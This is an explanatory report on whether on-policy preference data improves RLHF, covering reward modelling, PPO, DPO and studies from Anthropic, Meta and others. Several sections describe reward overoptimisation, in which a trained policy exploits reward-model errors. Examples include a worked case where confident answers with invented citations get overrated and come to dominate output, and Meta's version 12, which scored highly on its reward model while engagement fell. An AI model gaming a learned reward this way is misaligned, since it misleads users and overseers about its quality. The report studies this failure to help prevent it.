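# Does on-policy preference data make RLHF's reward learning and policy learning well aligned?

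## What is on-policy preference data, and how does RLHF use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A labeller reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a scoring model to them, and train the language model to give answers that score well. On-policy preference data consists of choices between answers that the language model being trained has just produced. In off-policy preference data, the answers come from other models, people, or a much older version of the same model.

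Developers generally assume that on-policy preference data is better than off-policy data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online RLHF textbook, Lambert lists this as an important assumption behind data collection but acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented".

A language model fresh from pre-training has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, which is not what users want from it. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this gap an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes part of the gap by having the model imitate good answers that people wrote. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct version. RLHF therefore also collects people's choices between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in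 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A user gives a language model a prompt, $x$, and the model returns a response, $y$. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good response on one try and a poor one on the next. The distribution is written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and a model described this way is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

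A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which a user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". The labeller preferred GPT-4's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. This pair would be off-policy data for training a third model, because neither response came from that model.

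### Learning a reward from the labels

RLHF assumes that an underlying score generates the labels. This is the oracle reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and nobody can observe it directly. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links it to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have oracle rewards 2, 1 and 0, labellers prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. They still pick C over A about one time in eight, which the formula treats as noise. Adding 100 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal the differences between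 rewards but not their absolute level.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

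where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If 73 of 100 labels favour A over B, the loss on those labels is smallest when the two scores differ by $\log(73/27)$, which is almost exactly 1, the true difference.

This loss is averaged only over the pairs in the dataset. If no pair contained C, the reward model would have to extrapolate C's score from A, B and the responses to other prompts. The source of the responses therefore matters, because it determines which responses the loss covers.

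### Training the policy on the learned reward

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average learned reward of the policy's own responses. The remaining term is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

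*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A policy that strays too far can exploit errors in the reward model, so the learned reward keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls (reward overoptimisation). Practice varies a good deal, though. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses a weight of only 0.001 and suggests that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

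The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the reward model has learned their rewards correctly.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
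|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still produces B slightly more often than A because the reference policy so rarely produced A. Halving $\beta$ gives the reward more weight.

Nobody can list every possible response to a real prompt, so developers approximate this solution with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

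### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Any policy therefore defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For the policy in the $\beta = 1$ column above, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Each is 0.77 below the original reward, so the differences between them are unchanged.

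Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$ for short, into the maximum-likelihood loss in place of a separate reward model. For a single preference pair the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{with}\quad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

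and the full loss is the average of this over all the pairs in the dataset.

Minimising the DPO loss fits the reward and trains the policy together. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. The basic method draws no samples from the policy during training, which saves compute but means that it learns only from the pairs in the dataset. The DPO paper's recipe begins with pairs sampled from the reference policy, but the paper correctly predicts that people would rather reuse public datasets. For datasets whose source model is unavailable, it suggests first fine-tuning a reference policy on the preferred responses, to narrow the mismatch between that policy and the source model.

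### Two things called "on-policy"

PPO is an on-policy algorithm because it learns from responses that the current policy has just produced. In a standard RLHF run, a reward model, not a person, scores these responses, and it learned from preference pairs that developers collected beforehand. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classes such training as a form of *offline* reinforcement learning, because all the information about the new responses' quality comes from old labels. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model must then score responses from a different distribution than the one it learned from.

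On-policy preference data consists of new response pairs sampled from the current policy and then labelled. The labels add information about the oracle reward for the kinds of responses the policy now produces. This report's question is about these labelled pairs, not the unlabelled samples that PPO draws during training.

Researchers sometimes use "online" both for methods that collect new preference labels during training and for methods that don't. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) found a clear advantage for online methods, but its online and offline methods learned from the same set of human preferences, and the online methods gathered no new ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) cites that result in support of online methods in general, although its own online method collects new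 labels throughout.

Because human labels are expensive, many researchers run experiments with a simulated labeller, a fixed reward model or language model that stands in for people. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which a large "gold" reward model labels the data for much smaller ones. In these experiments, the simulated labeller's score is the oracle reward, so its labels on new pairs add information, unlike labels from a reward model trained only on the old pairs.

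Definitions of "on-policy" also differ in how recent the model that generated the responses must be. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning proper, on-policy data for an update comes from the most recent policy, while people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. A workable compromise is to count preference pairs as on-policy if their responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

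### Offline, iterative and online collection

Whose responses the labels judge is one matter, and when the labels arrive is another. Asghari and colleagues compared the main schedules on a single model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, with prompts in batches of 64:

- In offline collection, the starting policy generates every pair. The developers then fit the reward model and optimise the policy, and gather nothing further.
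- In iterative collection, which they call periodic, the newly trained policy takes over the generating after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Each time, they train the reward model and the policy again from their starting points, on all the labels so far.
- In online collection, the reward model and the policy both take a small step after every batch, and the very next pairs come from the updated policy.

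DPO has the same variants. Guo and colleagues' online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, uses a larger language model to pick the better one, and updates the policy once before moving to the next prompt. Iterative DPO samples and labels responses in large batches.

When the labellers are people, collecting comparisons in rounds is usually the only practical choice. In 2022, Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. It called this "iterated online RLHF" and acknowledged that its use of "online" was unconventional. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the rounds as roughly weekly. It also notes that Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the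 training data throughout, so one of the standard examples of iterative collection used both on-policy and off-policy data.

Offline data can be on-policy at first. In the Gemma experiment, the policy that training started from generated the offline pairs, so they matched the policy exactly at the first update and less well at each later one. Guo and colleagues distinguish two sources of mismatch. An initial shift occurs if another model produced the pairs, and a gradual shift occurs as the policy moves away from its starting point. Online data is not always on-policy either, because an online method may also reuse samples from intermediate versions of the policy. *BPO* (2024) therefore reserves "on-policy" for methods that consistently train on samples from the current policy.

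### Two meanings of "well aligned"

The phrase can describe the policy that comes out of training, which is well aligned if it gives the responses that people prefer. Formally, such a policy does well on the oracle objective,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

which is the earlier objective with the oracle reward in place of the learned one.

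"Well aligned" can also describe the training process. In this sense, reward learning and policy learning are well aligned if a step that improves the fit to the labels also moves the policy towards a higher $J$. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *PILAF* that the two are "not inherently aligned". The likelihood loss measures how well the rewards predict labels on whatever pairs were sampled, while $J$ measures the quality of the policy's own responses. In DPO, the same parameters $\theta$ define both the reward and the policy, so one can compare the direction that lowers the loss with the direction that raises $J$.

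Neither kind of alignment guarantees the other. Training can produce a good policy but waste labels because reward learning and policy learning are poorly aligned. If the labels are biased, training will efficiently produce the wrong policy even when the two are perfectly aligned.

"Two stages" is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues call RLHF with a separate reward model "two-stage" and DPO "one-stage". Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, use "stages" for the early and late parts of preference training, which they think need different data. A DPO run can go through both of these stages. It is simplest to call reward learning and policy learning "phases" and to keep "stage" for early and late.

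## Why is on-policy data expected to work better?

The usual argument for on-policy data is based on distribution shift. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that collecting new labels during training can prevent this.

### How the scores go wrong

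Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have oracle rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A fourth response, D, is a confident answer with invented citations. Its oracle reward is −1 because labellers who check it dislike it. The starting policy gives D once in a thousand samples, so if labellers compare 100 pairs from that policy, there is an 82% chance that D appears in none of them. The reward model then has to extrapolate D's score from other responses. In this example, labellers have generally liked citations, so the reward model gives D a score of 4.

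Developers then train the policy on these scores with $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the exact solution of the RLHF objective before and after they correct D's score.

| Response | Oracle reward | First learned score | Starting policy | Policy trained on first scores | Policy trained on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10.0% | 48.5% | 66.0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 30.0% | 19.7% | 26.8% |
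| C | 0 | 0 | 59.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| D | −1 | 4 | 0.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

A response that almost never occurred now makes up a quarter of the policy's output because the reward model overrated it. The average learned reward is 2.23, but the average oracle reward is 0.90. Errors like this don't average out, because training shifts the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

The same process makes the error easy to find, even if nobody predicted that invented citations would be the problem. If developers sample new pairs from the trained policy, D appears in 46% of them. Labellers usually reject it, so the refitted reward model gives it a low score. A new round of training then gives the results in the last column, where the average oracle reward is 1.59.

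In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic tested for this drift by splitting its comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. It then trained a policy on one reward model and scored the policy's responses with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, which suggests the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one half of the data. The test can't detect errors that both halves share, so it probably understates the problem.

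Anthropic blamed a lack of data at high scores. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise argue that the initial model's responses mostly earn low rewards, so a reward model fitted to them is least reliable on the high-reward responses that training moves the policy toward. New labels fill that gap but may not restore all the lost accuracy, because good responses are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model, which was trained on every round of data, agreed with labellers on 74% of test pairs from the original model but only 67% of those from later RLHF policies.

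### A bad response that no pair contains

DPO has no separate reward model, but a fixed dataset can fail it in a similar way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, show how by rewriting the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)^\beta + R^\beta\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

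$R$ is a constant. The loss falls to zero if the probability of the rejected response, $y_l$, falls to zero, and no other bad response appears in the formula.

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt: a good one, G, with probability 0.2, and two bad ones, X with 0.3 and Y with 0.5. Every pair in the dataset compares G with X. DPO can eliminate X and reach zero loss, but X's probability then moves to G and Y. If they share it in proportion to their current probabilities, G rises from 0.20 to 0.29 and Y rises from 0.50 to 0.71, and the dataset has no pairs with Y to correct this. In general, if a bad response has probability $p$, the good response can't have a probability above $1-p$.

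On-policy sampling solves this problem. When we draw two new samples from this policy, one is G and the other is Y about 41% of the time. The labeller picks G, and the next update makes Y less likely. The more often a policy gives a bad response, the more often that response appears among the samples to be labelled.

Chen and colleagues simplify the example by assuming a single optimal response, and the argument also assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many responses, so lowering the probability of X may also lower that of a similar Y. In that case, the fixed dataset does better than the example suggests. An offline dataset would also lower the probability of Y if it happened to include Y from another model, so the advantage of on-policy sampling is that it finds Y automatically.

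### Where the assumption came from

The clearest early experiment predates RLHF on large language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The method requested comparisons throughout training, though at a declining rate. To test whether the timing mattered, the paper also tried a version that collected all its comparisons at the beginning. These tests used a simulated labeller that preferred the clip with the higher true reward, with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

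The version with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the two sides repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

That result fits the distribution-shift argument well, but it comes from an extreme case. The agents started by acting randomly, so the earliest clips contained hardly any competent play. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already gives reasonable answers, so the reward model should learn much more about good answers from the first batch of comparisons.

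Ziegler and colleagues extended the comparison to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four samples. In the offline condition, all the samples came from the original model. In the online condition, the policy kept supplying new samples, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

The results depended on the task. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and the two methods nearly tied. Labellers split 50–50 on cheerfulness and favoured the online model 52 to 48 on description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the online model's output 64% of the time on Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% on news articles. These numbers are noisy. In the same evaluation, the online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one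 trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers.

They also found continuous collection very difficult to operate. A bug in data gathering, reward learning or policy training made the whole run fail, and by the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's answers. For these practical reasons, they recommended collecting labels in batches instead, though they had not tested how large a batch could get before its data became too old.

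In 2022, Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three batches. The first 44,000 compared responses from its original 52-billion-parameter assistant. The next 52,000 used rejection sampling, in which the model typically generated 16 candidates and Anthropic kept the one an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from about five weeks of iterated online RLHF. Because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, Anthropic gave labellers several versions of the policy at once.

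Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To control for these differences, Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 original comparisons and the other on an equally large dataset drawn in equal parts from the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

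This rules out dataset size as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. Anthropic's RLHF runs all began from the original assistant, so the dataset that did worse was the one that matched the policy at the start of training. The more successful dataset had better responses from a wider range of models, and only a third of it came from RLHF policies. The experiment could equally be evidence that better and more varied data helps.

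Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the latest policy, and recommends collecting new preferences before each round of tuning. It reports no experiment in which Meta skipped that step.

Meta did not follow its own warning strictly. To increase diversity, it drew the two responses in each pair from different model variants. It also kept its open-source comparisons because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta's experience with fine-tuning shows that discarding old data can do harm. Up to its third RLHF version, it fine-tuned each policy only on the best-scoring samples from the version before, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding top samples from all earlier versions fixed this,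 although *Llama 2* gives no figures. Those samples were selected by a reward model, however, and were not pairs that people had labelled.

### Who collects on-policy pairs now?

Lambert calls human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip human labels and use AI feedback or existing reward models, which makes new preference pairs much cheaper to label.

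Lambert describes a tight schedule for teams that do pay people. A vendor supplies the labellers and delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. (Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage.) Teams spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and usually discard more of those early batches than of later ones. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. If the training pipeline isn't ready, the contract continues anyway, and labellers compare responses from models that the team doesn't trust.

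Meta still collected human comparisons in rounds for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions built between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, trained annotators judged responses in conversations from internal testing and real use. Some of the alternatives they ranked came from a pool of models and others from prompting a model to rewrite a response, so this data too was only roughly on-policy. Meta also used older Llama 3.1 preference data in a short DPO phase to fix safety and style problems, before reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples.

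Nie and colleagues measured the decline that *Llama 2* only asserted. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch. Agreement fell to 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December batches, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs from live chats with annotators, agreement fell from 60.8% to about 50%. When Meta added each new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch recovered, and accuracy on older batches held up.

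Old reward models clearly worked badly for Meta, but it is less clear whether the changing policy was the cause. If the policy had gradually moved away from the data the reward model was trained on, the reward model's accuracy should have kept falling from month to month. Instead, it dropped by 15 points at once and then stayed level. The conversations and the product were changing too, and any of the three changes could make one batch differ from the next.

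Another Meta test, labeled "on-policy vs. off-policy", compared sources of prompts. Training on conversations from the latest model's traffic raised a measure of how deeply users engaged by 10.6% over training on conversations from earlier versions. The policy wrote its own responses during training in both cases, so the gain isn't direct evidence about fresh preference pairs.

Even with frequent data collection, a single round of training could still go wrong. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, far above the usual range, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% when Meta released it. Meta now aims to keep that win rate below 65%. New labels cover responses from earlier policies, so a large enough update can still lead the policy to produce responses unlike any that were labeled.

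### Is the current policy the best source?

The theory and the early experiments give good reason to think that old data can be insufficient. If D or Y never appears in a dataset, more training on the same pairs may never make up for its absence. More labels on those pairs won't help much either, so the dataset needs new responses.

This argument doesn't require both responses in every new pair to come from the current policy. Labellers need to see D to correct it, but they could compare it with an answer from any model. Old pairs may also remain useful. Chen and colleagues tested different mixtures of old and new pairs on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, they got length-corrected win rates of 13.4% with only old pairs, 18.9% with only new ones and 20.7% with half of each.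 The new pairs had weaker labels because these came from the policy's implicit reward, so the old pairs may have helped partly because they were better labelled.

On-policy sampling is also much better at catching overrated responses than underrated ones. Suppose a response E is the reverse of D, with an oracle reward of 4 and a reward model score of −1, and the starting policy gives it once in a thousand samples. With correct scores, the best policy would give E about a quarter of the time. Training on the wrong score instead reduces E to roughly one sample in 83,000, so labellers who see only the policy's own responses will almost certainly never see it. A different model that often gives E could reveal the mistake in a handful of pairs.

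## How much does on-policy data help, and how fresh must it be?

The size of the gain depends heavily on how accurately the new responses are scored. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) summarizes earlier comparisons between PPO, which samples from the current policy, and offline DPO. PPO outperformed DPO by about 1% on average across benchmarks, but its potential gain was about 10% with a "gold" reward model standing in for the oracle reward. PPO's samples are equally fresh in both cases, so fresh sampling alone can't explain the larger gain.

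These are rough averages, but they show why it helps to separate the benefit of training on new samples from the benefit of labelling them.

### What do new labels add?

For human labels, the main evidence is still the GPT-2 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which labelling new samples during training clearly helped with summaries but made little difference for style. Guo and colleagues made this approach much cheaper by having a language model label each new pair.

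*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared this kind of online training with offline DPO on three tasks, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge how often each policy beat the reference policy. All the online methods except PPO levelled off at a higher win rate than offline DPO. PPO also trained on its own fresh samples, so a poor choice of algorithm can apparently cancel the advantage of fresh data.

The format of the labels also made a large difference. Methods that learned from an AI labeller's numerical scores needed three to five times fewer annotations than methods that learned from its choices between two responses, because a score also shows how much better one response is. The number of on-policy labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each label contains.

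### What do unlabelled samples add?

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, studied the gain from unlabelled samples with the preference data held fixed. They separated three errors:

- $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any prompt and response.
- $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from estimating a policy's average reward on a few responses instead of its whole distribution.
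- $\varepsilon_s$ is the same kind of error for prompts.

With no KL penalty, the true reward of the trained policy falls short of the best possible by at most

$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s \quad\text{(own samples)}, \qquad 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a \quad\text{(dataset responses only)}$$

Sampling from the policy removes $\varepsilon_a$ and costs only computing time. Adding unlabelled prompts reduces $\varepsilon_s$. Neither changes $\varepsilon_r$, which depends on the labels.

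These are upper limits, so they don't prove DPO does worse in practice. Li and colleagues therefore ran small simulations, with four or ten possible responses per prompt and 20 or 50 labelled pairs. The table gives the shortfall in true reward, so lower numbers are better. The last column shows the results when ten unlabelled prompts are added for every labelled pair.

| Simulation | DPO | Policy's own responses | Own responses and new prompts |
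|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features for reward and policy | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the neural-network simulation, new prompts helped even more than new responses, and most of that gain came from the first two unlabelled prompts per labelled pair. But 50 labelled prompts cover very little of a 50-dimensional input space, so there was a lot of room for improvement. None of the simulations involved a language model.

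### The same preferences, used online and offline

Tang and colleagues measured how much language models gain from unlabelled samples. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel four public preference datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. In the offline condition, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online condition, they trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's new samples.

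Both conditions used IPO, a variant of DPO that pushes the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The golden model scored each policy by comparing its responses with a strong baseline's.

Policies that move further from their starting point have had more opportunity to improve, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the largest differences in peak on summarisation and helpfulness. The comparison pooled offline results from many hyperparameter settings but used only one setting for online training, which favoured the offline side. It did not equalise compute, and online training uses more.

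Why did online training win when both sides started with the same preferences? Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

To test whether the online policy did better simply because it saw a wider range of responses, they saved every batch from an online run and used it as an offline dataset. Training on the batches in their original order reproduced the online result. Training on the same responses and labels in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it nearly caught up with the online result. So wider coverage was not enough by itself. However, losing one or two batches from the replay was enough to make the learning curves diverge sharply.

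Another possibility was that the offline responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and trained a fresh SFT policy on it. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT policy. Pairing responses from step 800 of online training with responses from step 4,000 also worked badly. Replacing the step-4,000 response with one from the SFT policy helped a great deal.

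A likely reason is that the loss changes the relative probability of the two responses in a pair. If a policy gives each of them once in a million samples, making one ten times as likely as the other barely affects what users see. The theory behind DPO and IPO avoids this problem by assuming that the dataset covers every possible response. In practice, it helps if the policy already gives at least one response in each pair reasonably often. (Some models have nevertheless done better with data from elsewhere, a matter for the next section.)

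The third explanation was that the separate preference model was a better judge than the offline policy. The preference model did judge better, ranking 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, against a peak of about 70% for offline policies used as judges. But online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they ranked slightly less than 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for offline policies. Offline training also made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely, and lowered the loss by making the rejected ones even less likely.

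Tang and colleagues also tested the remaining explanations, the loss function and the size of the policy. They tried a simpler loss that imitates the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one, and online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena. They also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the gap shrank only slowly as size increased.

Both tests weaken the case against coverage as an explanation for the gap. With the simpler loss, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. With larger policies, it came closer to online training on two of the three tasks. Coverage therefore explains little of the gap for a small policy trained with IPO, but it may explain much more for other losses and larger models.

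### When does on-policy sampling matter?

Tajwar and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between studies to how likely the reference policy is to produce the best responses. They compared training methods on simple bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and the full-scale preference datasets AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. On-policy sampling generally helped when the reference policy was unlikely to produce the highest-reward responses. When it already produced them often, offline supervised training could work well.

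Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If the starting policy gives the best response 60% of the time, 84% of the pairs sampled from it contain that response. If it gives the response 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs do. If early training then raised that 1% to 10%, 19% of newly sampled pairs would contain the best response, but an offline dataset would still have it in only 2%.

This works only if the reward model scores the rare response correctly. Otherwise, on-policy sampling can just as easily make an overrated response like D more common.

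Tajwar and colleagues also found that it helps to lower the probability of bad responses directly, which they call a negative gradient. A training step of size $\eta$ that only imitates the preferred response lowers the rejected response's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by $\eta\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. For a response with probability 1%, that is $0.01\eta$. DPO's contrastive loss lowers the same logit by an amount that doesn't shrink with the response's probability.

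The negative gradient helped most when the preference pairs contained responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Its benefits added to those of on-policy sampling. Both let a policy concentrate quickly on some of the high-reward responses, whereas imitation is meant to raise the probability of all of them and works more slowly. Offline DPO already has a negative gradient, so comparing online DPO with offline imitation would overstate how much fresh samples help.

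### Why would a separate reward model help?

The advantage of online training on old labels is puzzling, because neither the reward model nor the new samples add any information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO would produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where both can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The result holds even if the dataset covers few of the possible responses.

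By this reasoning, DPO and the reward-model method should have performed equally well in Li and colleagues' linear simulation with shared features. The 20% difference between them probably comes from incomplete optimisation, not from any information about the reward in the policy's samples.

But language models showed a clear gap even in a closely matched comparison. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline policy learned from human preferences with DPO. A reward model of the same size, trained on the same preferences, ranked 25 samples from the SFT policy for each prompt. Another DPO run used the best and worst samples as a preference pair. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

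At 1.4 billion parameters, the offline policy won 49.7% of these comparisons and the online policy won 56.1%. At 2.8 billion parameters, the offline policy won 54.9% and the online policy won 60.8%. The online policies took no more training steps than the offline ones and used no additional human labels.

The proposed explanation is that judging a response can be easier to learn than producing one. Many computing problems are similar. For example, checking a Sudoku solution is much faster than finding one. A reward model scores a finished summary, which might take only a fairly simple rule. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so it must account for everything that could follow.

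The mathematics makes this difference precise. If we set $\beta$ to 1 and leave out the reference policy, the best policy's logit for a next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \,\in\, \mathcal{Y}(s,a)} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(s,a)$ is the set of complete responses that begin with $s$ followed by $a$. A simple reward $r$ can lead to a very complicated $Q$, because the sum runs over every possible continuation. DPO has to learn $Q$ directly from the preference pairs. RLHF learns $r$ from the pairs and then uses computation to work out a policy that does well on it.

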